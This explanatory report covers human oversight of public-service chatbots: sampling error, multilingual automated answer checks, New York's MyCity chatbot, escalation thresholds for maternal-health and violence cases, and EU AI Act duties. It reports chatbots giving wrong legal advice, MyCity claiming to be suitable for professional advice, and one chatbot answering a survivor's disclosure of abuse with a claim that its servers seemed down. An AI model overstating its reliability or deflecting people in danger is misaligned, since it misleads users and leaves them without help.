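Users also bear most of the consequences of a missed error. Which? reports that people who follow a wrong answer still owe the tax and may face a penalty. They are unlikely to be excused because of the chatbot's mistake, since the app repeatedly tells them to check its answers. The warnings may therefore prevent some errors but make it harder for users to get relief when errors still occur.

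### What a sample can prove

Suppose reviewers score *n* randomly chosen answers and find that a share *p* is accurate. The 95% margin of error on either side of *p* is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For *p* = 0.90 and *n* = 1,338, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.09/1,338) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. If GDS's 90% comes from those 1,338 answers, the chatbot's true accuracy on such questions was probably between 88.4% and 91.6%. Halving the margin would take four times as many reviews.

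The real uncertainty is somewhat larger. The formula assumes that reviewers judge every answer correctly and that the answers are independent, but the 641 people in the app pilot could each ask several related questions. People who join a pilot may also ask different questions than the general public would. The margin applies to the average over all topics, so if 100 of the answers were about disability benefits, the margin for that topic would be about six points.

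*The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025) reports that the Canadian tax agency's chatbot, which Escoto describes as rule-based, gave the auditor general's team the wrong answer 66% of the time. The team asked it six questions and it answered two correctly, according to Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA’s $18 Million ‘Charlie’ Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*. By an exact calculation, that result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 4% to 78%. Other public AI tools got five of the six right, which is a reason for concern about Charlie, but six questions are too few to measure its error rate.

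An average also reveals little about rare, serious errors. The Open Data Institute tested general-purpose chatbots on questions about British government services and found them generally accurate, with some answers that were significantly wrong. Reviewers may easily miss such answers in a sample. If a share *h* of all answers is seriously harmful, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none of them is

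(1 − *h*)ⁿ.

This chance falls to 5% when *h* is about 3/*n*. If reviewers find no seriously harmful answers among *n*, they can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. For 1,338 answers, that limit is roughly 1 in 450. At that rate, more than 30 of 15,000 answers would be seriously harmful. GDS has not published a separate count of such answers, so this calculation is only an illustration.

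To rule out a rate of one harmful answer in 10,000, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 answers without finding a harmful one. At two minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours. Thirty thousand is about twice the number of questions GOV.UK Chat received in the seven weeks between its quiet release and its official launch.

| Answers reviewed | Hours at two minutes each | Margin of error if 90% are accurate | Highest rate of serious harm still plausible if reviewers find none |
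|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 | 5.9 points | 1 in 33 |
| 400 | 13 | 2.9 points | 1 in 133 |
| 1,338 | 45 | 1.6 points | 1 in 446 |
| 30,000 | 1,000 | 0.3 points | 1 in 10,000 |

The figures in the last column apply only if reviewers recognise every harmful answer they read. If they recognise only half, they need twice as many reviews for the same assurance, so ruling out a rate of 1 harmful answer in 10,000 would take 60,000 reviews.

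Few services can afford to have staff read every answer, so they rely on software to flag likely errors. In an invented example, a chatbot sends 10,000 answers in a month, of which 20 are seriously wrong. The software flags 300 answers, including 12 of the 20. Staff read the flagged answers in ten hours and find up to 12 serious errors, whereas 300 answers chosen at random would contain 0.6 on average. But staff cannot tell from the flagged answers how many errors the software missed. To estimate that, they also have to read a random sample of the unflagged answers, even though they will usually find no serious errors there.

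### Who and what the sample includes

A large sample can mislead if it contains few of the questions that tend to be answered wrongly. The Canada Revenue Agency told members of parliament that it had evaluated over 100,000 calls to its telephone staff in a year (*Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)*, 2025). About 80% concerned a caller's own tax file, and the agency reported 94% accuracy for those.

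The Auditor General of Canada tested general tax questions instead. Her staff made 167 calls between February and May 2025. *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* reports that telephone staff accurately answered only 17% of the questions on individual tax, 54% of those on business tax and 56% of those on benefits. Both the agency and the auditor could be right, because they tested different questions. Similarly, a chatbot service could have high overall accuracy but answer questions about appeals poorly, if thousands of its questions were about opening hours. Its staff should report accuracy separately for each kind of question and read extra answers on the riskiest ones.

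The telephone test is also relevant to judging chatbot errors, because people who can't get an answer from a chatbot may ring a helpline that gives less accurate answers. But nobody asked the telephone staff and GOV.UK Chat the same questions, so comparing the 17% with the 90% doesn't show which is more accurate.

The Canadian trials of AI Answers used subject experts on a larger scale than most. In the second trial, experts scored 994 of 2,866 answers and found 95% accurate. In the third, 1,155 of 3,222 answers were scored and 96.7% were found accurate, although 174 of those scores came from software. FWD50's *Don't bolt audits on* (2026) reports that experts from 15 departments scored at least 30% of all answers over four trials. The Canada.ca Experience Office gives inconsistent figures for the first trial, saying that 800 questions were scored but also that 13% were, which would be about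 230. Its figure of 30% for the first three trials combined fits the smaller number.

Canada's 95% and Britain's 90% may rest on different definitions, so they do not show that AI Answers is the better chatbot. GDS requires an answer to meet every standard of published content. That may be closer to Canada's definition of a "golden" answer, one that is fully correct and useful, than to its definition of an accurate one. In the second Canadian trial, only 80.5% of the scored answers were golden.

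The Canadian team also found slightly more errors in answers to follow-up questions, which is a reason to sample whole conversations as well as single answers. A reviewer who sees only "yes, you can still appeal" cannot know that the user mentioned a six-week-old decision three messages earlier.

### Automated checks in English and Farsi

Staff who depend on flags need to know whether the software applies the same standard in every language. Pakzad and Nissani tested this for Mozilla.ai, a company that develops open-source AI tools, in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*. They used 60 scenarios, 30 questions in English and the same 30 in Farsi. Asylum seekers might ask a chatbot these questions, or officials might use them to prepare interviews. Three language models answered them.

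Three automated checks then tested each answer against a written policy, once with the policy in English and once in Farsi. For example, the policy required answers to acknowledge when rules vary by region or may have changed. One author, who is fluent in Farsi and has done research on migration, scored the same answers by hand.

The two versions of the policy had the same meaning, so each answer should have received the same verdict under both. The table shows how often the verdicts differed. FlowJudge and Glider score answers on five-point scales, so for them the table counts only differences of at least two points. The third check used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, which gave only a pass or a fail. The ranges cover the three models that wrote the answers.

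| Automated check | Verdict changed with the language of the policy | Compared with the human scores |
|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge | 0% to 3.3% of answers | More lenient, by 0.4 to 1.2 points |
| Glider | 36% to 53% | Stricter, by 0.5 to 1.8 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 10% to 21% | Usually failed more answers |

FlowJudge looks the most reliable in the middle column partly because it gave nearly everything a high score, which made it consistent. The human reviewer gave the Farsi answers from one model, Mistral Small, an average of 3.55 out of 5, while FlowJudge gave them about 4.7. A service that used FlowJudge to find bad answers in Farsi might receive few flags and wrongly conclude that the answers were good.

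Too many flags cause a different problem. GPT-5-nano failed 11 of Mistral Small's 30 English answers with the English policy, but only three with the Farsi policy. The human reviewer failed none. Staff would have spent time checking up to 11 acceptable answers, and after enough false alarms they might start dismissing flags without reading the answers properly.

The explanations that came with the verdicts sometimes described faults that the answers did not have. Glider criticised one answer for misusing names that did not appear in it. FlowJudge marked another as dangerous for discouraging medical help, but the answer had not discouraged it. This happened more often when the policy or the conversation was in Farsi. A supervisor who doesn't read Farsi would have to rely on the explanation and might try to correct a fault that did not exist.

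In one of the questions, an Iranian in Milan whose asylum claim had failed asked how many days there were to appeal. The models gave periods of around 15 and 30 days, and their English and Farsi answers did not always agree. FlowJudge still described one response as fully compliant and factual. None of the checks could search for the rule or open a document, so they could not verify a deadline.

The test was too small to measure how many unsafe answers the checks would miss. On the pass-or-fail scale, the human reviewer failed only seven of the 180 answers, and other reviewers might have judged differently. Pakzad and Nissani ran FlowJudge and Glider only once each, and some of the models are now old. Newer checks that can look things up would probably do better on deadlines. Still, the differences between the two policy versions are large enough that a service should test its checks in each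 language it offers and have someone who reads that language sample the unflagged answers.

Some services limit the problem by design. According to Which?, GOV.UK Chat offers no translation because the government cannot yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate. AI Answers translates each question into English, answers it and translates the answer back. In the second Canadian trial, scores for 94 answers in 22 other languages were similar to those for English and French, but the trial scored only about four answers in each of those 22 languages.

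### The MyCity chatbot in New York

New York City launched a generative chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. It was part of MyCity, a large project to put city services online, and drew on more than 2,000 web pages. In March 2024, journalists from The Markup and THE CITY tested it with basic questions. It told them that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash and that landlords could reject tenants who paid with housing vouchers. The first two are illegal in New York, and so is the third except in rare cases. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) also reports that the chatbot gave a tenants' lawyer a flat "no" to a question about withholding rent, but gave the journalists very different replies to the same wording.

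A city spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024) first defended the chatbot by pointing to its disclaimers, links for checking answers and feedback option. Mayor Eric Adams said staff would fix the problems, and the city left the chatbot online in the meantime. One of his advisers compared the chatbot to early digital maps, which also improved with use.

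Real use helps developers find faults, as it did in the GOV.UK pilots. But New York already knew of specific chatbot answers that encouraged employers to break the law, and it could have blocked questions on those subjects until it had corrected the answers. Instead, the city made the warning more prominent and told users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, the chatbot said yes. The city later improved some answers and appeared to restrict the range of questions.

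The city also reviewed the chatbot's performance each week and reported more than 95% accuracy. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) disputes this figure. The city had divided by the number of prompts it had recorded rather than the number of questions users had asked. Dividing by questions asked, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. The city also excluded answers it had classed as having "room for improvement" from its accuracy rate.

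User feedback was equally inconclusive. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors emphasised that 71% of the ratings were negative. The city divided the negative ratings by all responses and got about 2.25%, which assumes that everyone who gave no rating was satisfied. The auditors' percentage may exaggerate dissatisfaction, because annoyed users are probably more likely to rate an answer. Neither percentage measures whether the answers were correct.

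The city's staff had found that the chatbot did not answer 23 of 48 questions it should have answered. The auditors found that small changes in wording could decide whether someone got help. The chatbot gave no useful answer about summer programmes for a "kid 5 year old" but a detailed one for a "5 year old kid". People who speak English as a second language are more likely to write the first version.

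The auditors also asked the chatbot twice where a restaurant could put its rubbish. It first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer. The city's report for August had recorded no inconsistent responses. Reviewers who read each logged answer once can easily miss such inconsistencies, so staff also need to ask the chatbot the same question several times and compare the replies.

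City officials told the auditors they had no plans to move the chatbot out of its test phase. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot, which cost around half a million dollars, "functionally unusable" and said that cutting it could save money. A member of his transition team had seen the journalists' reports, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down, 22 months after the journalists first reported its errors.

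## Passing a conversation to a person

A correct answer from a chatbot may still leave someone without help. A refugee whose food card is blocked needs a person who can open her file, even if the chatbot explains the appeal well. Escalation fails if the chatbot does not detect that she needs a person, or if it puts her message in a queue that nobody is reading.

### One escalation, step by step

Suppose a user writes, "card dead 3 days, baby not eating". The chatbot could transfer her to a person when she presses a button to ask for one, when the software detects the words "not eating", or when a language model judges that a child may be ill. A chatbot that relies on the button would keep explaining how to reset a PIN, because she hasn't asked for a person.

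This message probably needs two people, because a caseworker can find out why the card stopped working but cannot assess a sick baby. Many services have several levels of staff for this reason. MomConnect, the South African health department's messaging service for pregnant women and new mothers, had a help desk whose operators sent standard answers to common questions. According to IDinsight, which developed software for the service, operators passed a question to a trained midwife when no standard answer fitted. This saves the midwife's time, but an urgent message has to skip the lower levels or it will wait at each of them.

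The recipient needs the conversation so far, the reason for the alert and a way to reach the user. If the chatbot has already told the refugee to reset her PIN, the caseworker should know so they can correct the advice. When this information is missing, staff have to reconstruct it. Practitioners in the IFRC study described collecting details missing from chats and copying chat information into other systems. An anonymous chatbot has no case number to pass on, so it must ask for one during the transfer and explain who will see it.

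The refugee needs to know roughly how long she will wait and what to do in the meantime. "A colleague will contact you" tells her neither. A better message would tell her that a caseworker will write by ten the next morning and that she should take the baby to the clinic now.

Some chatbots send only this second kind of advice. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for pregnant women in India that responds to danger signs with an expert-written text telling the woman to seek care. The text arrives at any hour and contains no invented advice. But no staff member learns that she is in danger, so nobody can check whether she reached a hospital.

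Finally, someone has to confirm that the case is closed. One named person should keep it until the card works or the appeal has been filed, and until someone has seen the baby. Sending the refugee's message to the right department does not close the case, and neither does a caseworker's promise to look into it.

### What triggers a transfer

Rule-based chatbots usually pass a conversation to staff when the user picks a menu option such as "talk to a person". This is simple and leaves the decision with the user. If the option is three menus down, only persistent users will reach it, but if it is on every screen, it will also attract people who could have found basic information, such as opening hours, themselves. Developers can also set the chatbot to transfer anyone who has gone through the same menu twice.

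A keyword chatbot can transfer a user after several failed matches or when a message contains a danger word. IDinsight's *Using AI to improve maternal health chatbots in South Africa* describes an early version of MomConnect's question-answering software that flagged messages by keywords of medical urgency. Staff can read the keyword list and add to it in minutes. But the software responds to a word regardless of what the user means by it, and it does not count a question matched to the wrong answer as a failed match.

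A language model can judge the whole message. Zhao and Samey, in *Enhancing Maternal Healthcare*, trained a small one for MomConnect and gave it a list of danger signs, such as bleeding, trouble breathing and a baby that moves less. For each message, the model names the sign that fits best, explains its choice and gives a probability, in steps of 0.05, that the message matches a danger sign. The service can then decide how high the probability must be before it alerts someone. Among the model's errors, Zhao and Samey found several ambiguous messages that a human operator would have to judge on the spot.

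Other services escalate by topic. Kem, a health chatbot that the company mDoc runs in Nigeria, passes anything sensitive to mDoc's coaches, according to Frontier Tech Hub's *From scripts to systems*. This rule is easy to explain to staff, as long as they agree on what "sensitive" includes.

Software can also pass a conversation to a person when it is uncertain, but its uncertainty is easy to misread. PROMPTS is a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya, run by the non-profit Jacaranda Health. *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya*, by Zhang, Guo and colleagues, describes the version that Jacaranda introduced in June 2022. It sorted each message into one of 58 topics. If it was more than 75% confident of the topic, it sent the standard answer that clinicians had approved.

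That confidence measures how clearly a message belongs to a topic, not how dangerous the situation is. A woman who writes that she has a terrible headache and sees spots may well get a confident match and the standard text on headaches in pregnancy. Jha and colleagues treat a severe headache with vision changes during pregnancy as a crisis because it can signal pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. PROMPTS also calculated a risk score to put urgent messages at the top of the queue, but it derived the score from the topics, so a mild headache and a dangerous one could score much the same.

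As a useful second trigger, PROMPTS asked the woman after each automatic answer whether it had helped. If she replied "yes", the system closed the case. Any other reply, or no reply, alerted the help desk. Treating silence as a possible failure takes staff time, since many satisfied people never reply, but it protects women who give up or become too ill to write. The check still misses women who say "yes" to a reassuring answer that was wrong for them.

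Developers can instruct a generative chatbot to transfer the user to a person when an answer is uncertain. This would not have helped the refugee whose chatbot invented a payment-system update, because the answer contained no sign of uncertainty.

The table gives invented examples of how each trigger can go wrong.

| Trigger | False alarm | Missed case |
|---|---|---|
| Menu option | Someone asks for a person to find out when the shop opens | A frightened user does not look for the button |
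| Danger word | "My food card is dead" | "He has been very quiet since last night" |
| Model's judgement of risk | A student asks about the signs of pre-eclampsia | A user mentions bleeding as an aside in a question about vitamins |
| Sensitive topic | A user asks what a women's centre does | A user asks for the first bus out of town and does not say why |
| Low confidence | A badly misspelt question about opening hours | A dangerous headache that clearly matches the topic "headache" |

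Since the triggers miss different people, it makes sense to combine them. In the Indian chatbot, fixed rules first look for explicit signs of a medical emergency, a mental health crisis or domestic violence. A second program then compares the meaning of the message with known symptoms, to catch indirect descriptions. The language model can still advise the woman to seek care when it writes an ordinary answer. In a test on 150 labelled messages, the first two steps detected 86.7% of the emergencies.

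### Setting the threshold

Suppose a service has 10,000 conversations in a month, and in 100 of them the user needs urgent help. Its trigger for alerting staff catches 90% of these, missing 10 conversations, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. Staff receive 585 alerts, of which 90 are real and 495 are false.

Only about 15% of the alerts are real, even though the trigger correctly ignores 95% of ordinary conversations, because ordinary conversations outnumber urgent ones 99 to 1. If 500 of the 10,000 users needed urgent help, the same trigger would produce 925 alerts, and nearly half would be real.

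Staff can change the balance by moving the threshold. The table compares the trigger with a stricter and a looser version. All the rates are invented, and the hours include two minutes to look at each alert but not the time spent helping people.

| Threshold | Urgent cases caught | Others wrongly flagged | Alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Hours to look at them | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
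| Strict | 75% | 1% | 174 | 43% | 5.8 | 25 |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 585 | 15% | 19.5 | 10 |
| Loose | 97% | 15% | 1,582 | 6% | 52.7 | 3 |

Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one adds 411 alerts and finds 15 more people, which is about 27 extra alerts, or 55 minutes of reading, for each person. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one adds another 997 alerts and finds seven more people, which is about 142 alerts, or nearly five hours of reading, for each person. Those five hours are well spent if the danger is a baby who cannot breathe, but for a missed top-up on a food card, a service would probably help more people by using the time elsewhere.

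The figures in the table also depend on staff recognising every real alert. If staff wrongly dismiss one in ten at the middle threshold, they lose nine of the 90 real cases, so 19 people in all get no help. At the loose threshold, where 94% of alerts are false, staff may become less attentive. If they dismiss one in five real alerts, they lose about 19 of the 97, and 22 people get no help. Staff would then have three times as much to read as at the middle threshold, and more people would go without help.

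A service that uses a language model may set its threshold in words. *Script Gap* (2025), an evaluation of medical triage in Indian languages, instructs the model to choose "emergency" whenever a message could reasonably match a danger sign, even if the user gives no details of severity. This threshold is loose, and measuring how loose requires counting the alerts it produces on real messages.

Services can avoid using a single cut-off. The Indian chatbot separates emergencies from problems that need same-day care. In unclear cases, a chatbot can also ask a question such as "Is anyone ill or in danger right now?" This takes no staff time, and the reply may show whether a person needs to step in, although someone in serious trouble may not answer.

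### Nurses at Noora Health

The most detailed figures on errors come from Noora Health, a non-profit that supports families in India after they leave hospital. Its nurses and doctors answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp. Software flags likely emergencies for the nurses but does not write to patients. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) compares the old software with its replacement.

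The old software had a language model judge whether each message was an emergency, using a list of danger signs. In the new software, the model only translates the message and extracts the symptoms and circumstances, using a vocabulary that links 745 everyday phrases to 184 symptoms. A separate program then applies rules written by clinicians, initially 231. One rule makes seizures an emergency for anyone. Another makes reduced movement of the baby an emergency only from about the fourth month of pregnancy.

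The team tested both systems and an intermediate one, in which the language model received the clinicians' rules and made the decision itself. The test set contained 427 real messages, 147 of which clinicians had classed as emergencies. The message counts below are calculated from the percentages that Jagga and colleagues report.

| Set-up | Emergencies caught, of 147 | Emergencies missed | False alarms, of 280 other messages |
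|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of danger signs | 83 | 64 | 44 |
| Model with the clinicians' rules | 123 | 24 | 87 |
| Model extracts symptoms, program applies the rules | 119 | 28 | 73 |

The clinicians' rules made the largest difference. With them, the model caught 40 more emergencies but also raised 43 more false alarms. The last two set-ups performed too similarly for a test of this size to show which was better. Noora Health chose the last one because staff can see which step caused an error.

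One woman wrote that her blood pressure had risen to 167. The model extracted the right symptom, but she was registered under general health and the rule covered only women registered as having high-risk pregnancies. Clinicians could fix this by widening the rule. Another woman asked what to do if there was swelling on her unborn baby's lungs, and the model recorded that she herself had trouble breathing. That error was for the engineers to fix. By September 2026, the clinicians had added 48 rules without needing the engineers to retest the model.

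From June 2026, the new software sorted 152,421 live messages and flagged 28,535 of them, or 18.7%. Nurses marked about 5,100 of the flagged messages (17.8%) as false alarms, compared with 38% in the test. In the test, the software flagged 26% of the messages that were not emergencies. At that rate, it would have flagged more than 18.7% of the live messages even if none had been emergencies, so the live messages were probably easier to judge. Nurses in a hurry may also have left some false alarms unmarked, and Noora Health plans to check how accurate their markings are.

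The nurses did not report more missed emergencies than before, but Jagga and colleagues do not say how many there were. The right answer is also not always clear. Two clinicians who labelled the messages independently disagreed on 17% of them.

Noora Health can tolerate missed alerts better than many services because its staff also answer the unflagged messages. If an emergency is missed, the user waits longer than they should, but a nurse still reads the message. If a chatbot answers everything it does not flag, nobody reads the missed message unless the user writes again.

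### MomConnect and PROMPTS

MomConnect's help desk shows how quickly demand can outgrow a team. In 2018 it received an average of 250 questions a day, from 6% of its users, according to *Mobile health messaging service and helpdesk for South African mothers (MomConnect)* (Barron, Peter and colleagues, 2018). After the service moved to WhatsApp, the daily average rose to more than 1,000. IDinsight reports that at peak times, three operators received over 1,200 messages a day, or more than 400 each. It gives the example of a pregnant woman who could not feel her baby move and had to wait for a reply.

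The service then introduced Ask-A-Question, software that matches questions to stored answers and sends urgent questions to the help desk. Reach Digital Health's *The Power of Dialogue* reports that the software had handled over 880,000 questions by 2025, and that about 100,000 urgent ones had needed a person by May 2025. If both figures cover the same period, about 11% of the questions went to staff as urgent.

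Reach Digital Health also reports 85% accuracy in detecting urgency, but accuracy alone doesn't show how well the software finds urgent messages. If 11% of messages are urgent, software that never raised an alert would be right 89% of the time, though the 85% may come from a test with a different mix of messages. Judging the software would require the share of urgent messages caught and the share of ordinary ones wrongly flagged, as in Noora Health's test.

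Zhang and colleagues put the total for PROMPTS at about 1.1 million text messages a month. The help desk must have received far fewer questions, since the database that Jacaranda had used since July 2021 held only 939,819 messages. The larger figure may include replies to automatic reminders. In tests on older messages, the 2022 software chose the same topic as the help-desk staff 77.5% of the time. When it labelled a message as about bleeding, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 60% for its predecessor. These figures do not measure how many messages about bleeding it labelled as something else. A senior official estimated that automatic replies had reduced the help desk's workload by about 12%.

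PROMPTS has since moved to its own language model, UlizaMama, according to The Agency Fund's *Jacaranda Health*, so these error rates describe an earlier system.

Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, report that PROMPTS answered roughly 86% of messages automatically, and that trained agents handled the rest around the clock and responded to high-priority cases within a minute. These figures come from earlier accounts of the service, and the trial did not measure them.

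The trial measured whether PROMPTS changed what women knew and did. It covered 6,139 pregnant women at 40 health facilities. Half of the facilities, chosen at random, invited women to join the service. Women at these facilities later knew slightly more about pregnancy and newborn health than women at the other facilities, and did slightly better on routine care. But the estimated effect on whether women sought care for danger signs was positive but small, and it was not statistically significant.

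This is weak evidence against the help desk, because the trial tested the whole service and relied on women's own reports. Most of the women may never have sent an urgent message. But it suggests that a fast reply should not count as proof that someone reached a hospital. AI4D, a programme that supports AI projects in developing countries, states that PROMPTS successfully routes 90% of high-risk cases to hospital care. "Routes" might mean that an agent told the woman to go, or that she arrived.

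Because a woman who knows she should go to hospital may have no way to get there, Jacaranda connected PROMPTS to an ambulance dispatch service in Kakamega County. Waita and Bwire (2024), in *Leveraging private sector partnerships to sustainably connect high-risk mothers to emergency transport*, report that this connected 1,371 women to care in ten months and cut response times by 90%. Although both work for Jacaranda, their count of women connected to care is more useful than the number of alerts, because it comes closer to recording what happened to the women.

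### When nobody is on duty

An accurate trigger for passing a conversation to a person is of little use when no one is on duty. If a chatbot tells a refugee "I am passing you to a colleague" at eleven on a Friday night and the help desk opens on Monday, she can end up worse off than if it had promised nothing, because she waits. She might have rung a hotline or asked a neighbour for help if the chatbot had told her the office was closed.

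The backlog also affects people who write later. If the 585 monthly alerts in the earlier example arrived evenly, about 50 would be waiting on Monday morning, and perhaps eight of them would be real. Staff who open them in order of arrival could reach the most urgent one last. Delay may also make the help less effective. Frontier Tech Hub refers to evidence from telephone helplines that counselling has less effect when replies take longer.

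A service without night staff can at least have the chatbot tell people at night when someone will reply and give them the number of an emergency service that is open. Staff need to call that number at night occasionally, because if the hotline closes, the chatbot will keep giving out its number until someone removes it. The service could also pay a partner to take urgent cases outside office hours, if the partner can see the conversation and speaks the user's language.

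GOV.UK Chat could not transfer users to an adviser during its pilots, although the Government Digital Service found that some users wanted to speak to one with access to their personal information. The Government Digital Service gives no detailed reason for the lack of transfers, but one may be that it runs the website, while the departments responsible for tax, benefits and visas hold the files and employ the advisers. To transfer a question about a late benefit payment, the chatbot would have to identify the right department and find an adviser who was free. The adviser would then have to confirm the user's identity before opening the file.

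In the longer term, the Government Digital Service plans to connect users to departmental support staff within the same chat window. Users would not have to explain their problem again, but departments would also hear from people who might otherwise have given up. Departmental advisers would need time for these conversations.

### Survivors of gender-based violence

Gender-based violence is violence against someone because of their gender, such as rape or abuse by a partner. Conversations about it are the hardest to pass to a person, because the transfer itself can put the survivor in danger. In *Enabling access or automating empathy?*, Spencer and Masboungi (2025) examined whether chatbots that use large language models could support survivors in wars and humanitarian emergencies. They reviewed research, interviewed experts and studied five mental health chatbots. They did not interview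 survivors, because they lacked the resources to do so safely.

Survivors often describe violence indirectly, in terms that differ between communities. A woman may write only that things are bad at home. A list of words such as "rape" and "hit" would miss this message, and a threshold loose enough to catch it would also flag many people who had quarrelled about money. A false alarm about the food card takes staff a few minutes, but a worker who calls back about "the violence you reported" could expose a woman to her husband's anger whether or not the alert was correct.

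Spencer and Masboungi point out that families may share phones, and that male relatives or the abuser may monitor them. When a woman reports abuse to a chatbot, a safer reply would therefore not mention violence. It could ask whether this is a good time to talk and let her choose how and when someone contacts her. The worker who receives the case needs to see her choice before doing anything else.

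A transfer can also have legal consequences. In some places, service providers must report rape and sexual violence to the police, even if the survivor does not want them to. All five chatbots promised confidentiality or anonymity, which may encourage people to reveal more. Yet the terms of ChatCare, the Kenya Red Cross chatbot, warned users that it could not guarantee the security of their data and told them not to share personal information. A woman who believes she is writing anonymously should learn about any duty to report before the chatbot connects her to someone who has that duty.

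Some chatbots decline to discuss violence. When Spencer and Masboungi asked Elomia, a commercial chatbot, about abuse, it repeatedly displayed a notice that the app was not sufficient for abuse, trauma or crisis, and offered a hotline. They regard this as a strong safeguard but worry that it could distress people. A survivor sent from one service to another may stop looking for help. Passing the conversation directly to a trained worker would reduce that risk, if the survivor agreed and a worker was available.

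When one of the two authors posed as a survivor and disclosed violence to another chatbot, it repeatedly replied that its servers seemed to be down and asked her to try later. A survivor who receives such a reply may not try again. The chatbot could still have shown a fixed message with a local number if that message had been stored separately from the language model.

The number also has to reach a service that can help. Specialised care for survivors is scarce in many emergencies, and cuts to aid budgets have closed some services. Spencer and Masboungi recommend using chatbots only where people also provide services, and conclude that the risks of chatbots that offer survivors therapy in emergencies currently outweigh the benefits. The main counterargument is that many people have no therapist, so the alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all. That argument is stronger for information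 than for therapy. myPlan, a rule-based chatbot designed with survivors, helps people abused by a partner make decisions about their safety, which can be useful even where there is no clinic nearby.

Organisations cannot avoid the problem by limiting a chatbot to other subjects. Chayn, a non-profit run by survivors and their allies, built one to direct women to online resources and local support. Although survivors took part in every stage of the design and the team added several safeguards, the chat logs showed people using it as a crisis service, and Chayn retired it in 2020. A chatbot about food cards will probably receive such messages too. Before launch, the agency needs a reply that specialists in gender-based violence have approved, a trained person to receive the cases, and someone to regularly check that the services on its referral list are still open.

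## What laws and policies require

The refugee with the blocked food card might deal with two chatbots. An *information chatbot* explains why cards stop working and how to appeal. An *eligibility chatbot* asks about her household, compares her answers with the programme's rules and recommends to a caseworker whether she should stay on the list. A mistake by either could cost her the food money, but most legal duties to provide human oversight cover only the eligibility chatbot, because lawmakers wrote them for decisions about individuals. If the information chatbot gives her the wrong deadline, she usually has to rely on older rules about careless statements, and some aid agencies are immune from those too.

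### High-risk uses in the European Union

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists *high-risk* uses of AI. According to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these include systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or revoke them. If a welfare office in an EU country issues the card, the eligibility chatbot fits this description. Annex III also covers the examination of asylum, visa and residence applications, and the triage of emergency patients. Software that picks out urgent medical messages, like Noora Health's in India, might therefore count as high-risk in Europe even though it doesn't decide who gets benefits.

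A chatbot is not on the list of high-risk systems as long as it only gives information. In draft guidelines from May 2026, the European Commission says a system that suggests suitable support services and pre-fills the applications is not high-risk, because it does not evaluate eligibility. A system that only recommends which official should assess an application is not high-risk either.

The boundary is less clear in conversation. If the information chatbot tells the refugee that she doesn't qualify, she may never apply, which has the same effect on her as a refusal. Yet the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, not on how users react. An office that let the chatbot withhold the application form from people who seemed ineligible would probably cross that boundary.

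Under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not change a system's classification, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, so an office cannot avoid the high-risk class by leaving the final decision to a caseworker. Listed systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they do not materially influence the decision, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*. A chatbot that recommends whether a household keeps its food card would hardly qualify.

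Two articles then govern oversight. Article 14 covers the *provider*, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed under its own name. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

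Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets duties for the *deployer*, here the welfare office that uses the chatbot. The office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. A caseworker who needs a manager's permission to reject the chatbot's recommendation arguably lacks the authority that Article 26 requires.

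Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, kept the wording of both but postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A refugee whose welfare office bought its eligibility chatbot in 2026 may therefore have to wait almost four years for these protections.

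A lack of technical standards was one reason for the delay. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updates. Offices preparing for 2027 therefore have the general wording of Article 14 but no agreed way to show that their oversight is effective.

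### Telling people they are talking to a machine

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people, including information chatbots, to design them so that users know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include public-service chatbots among the systems covered. A public authority that builds a chatbot for its own use counts as the provider.

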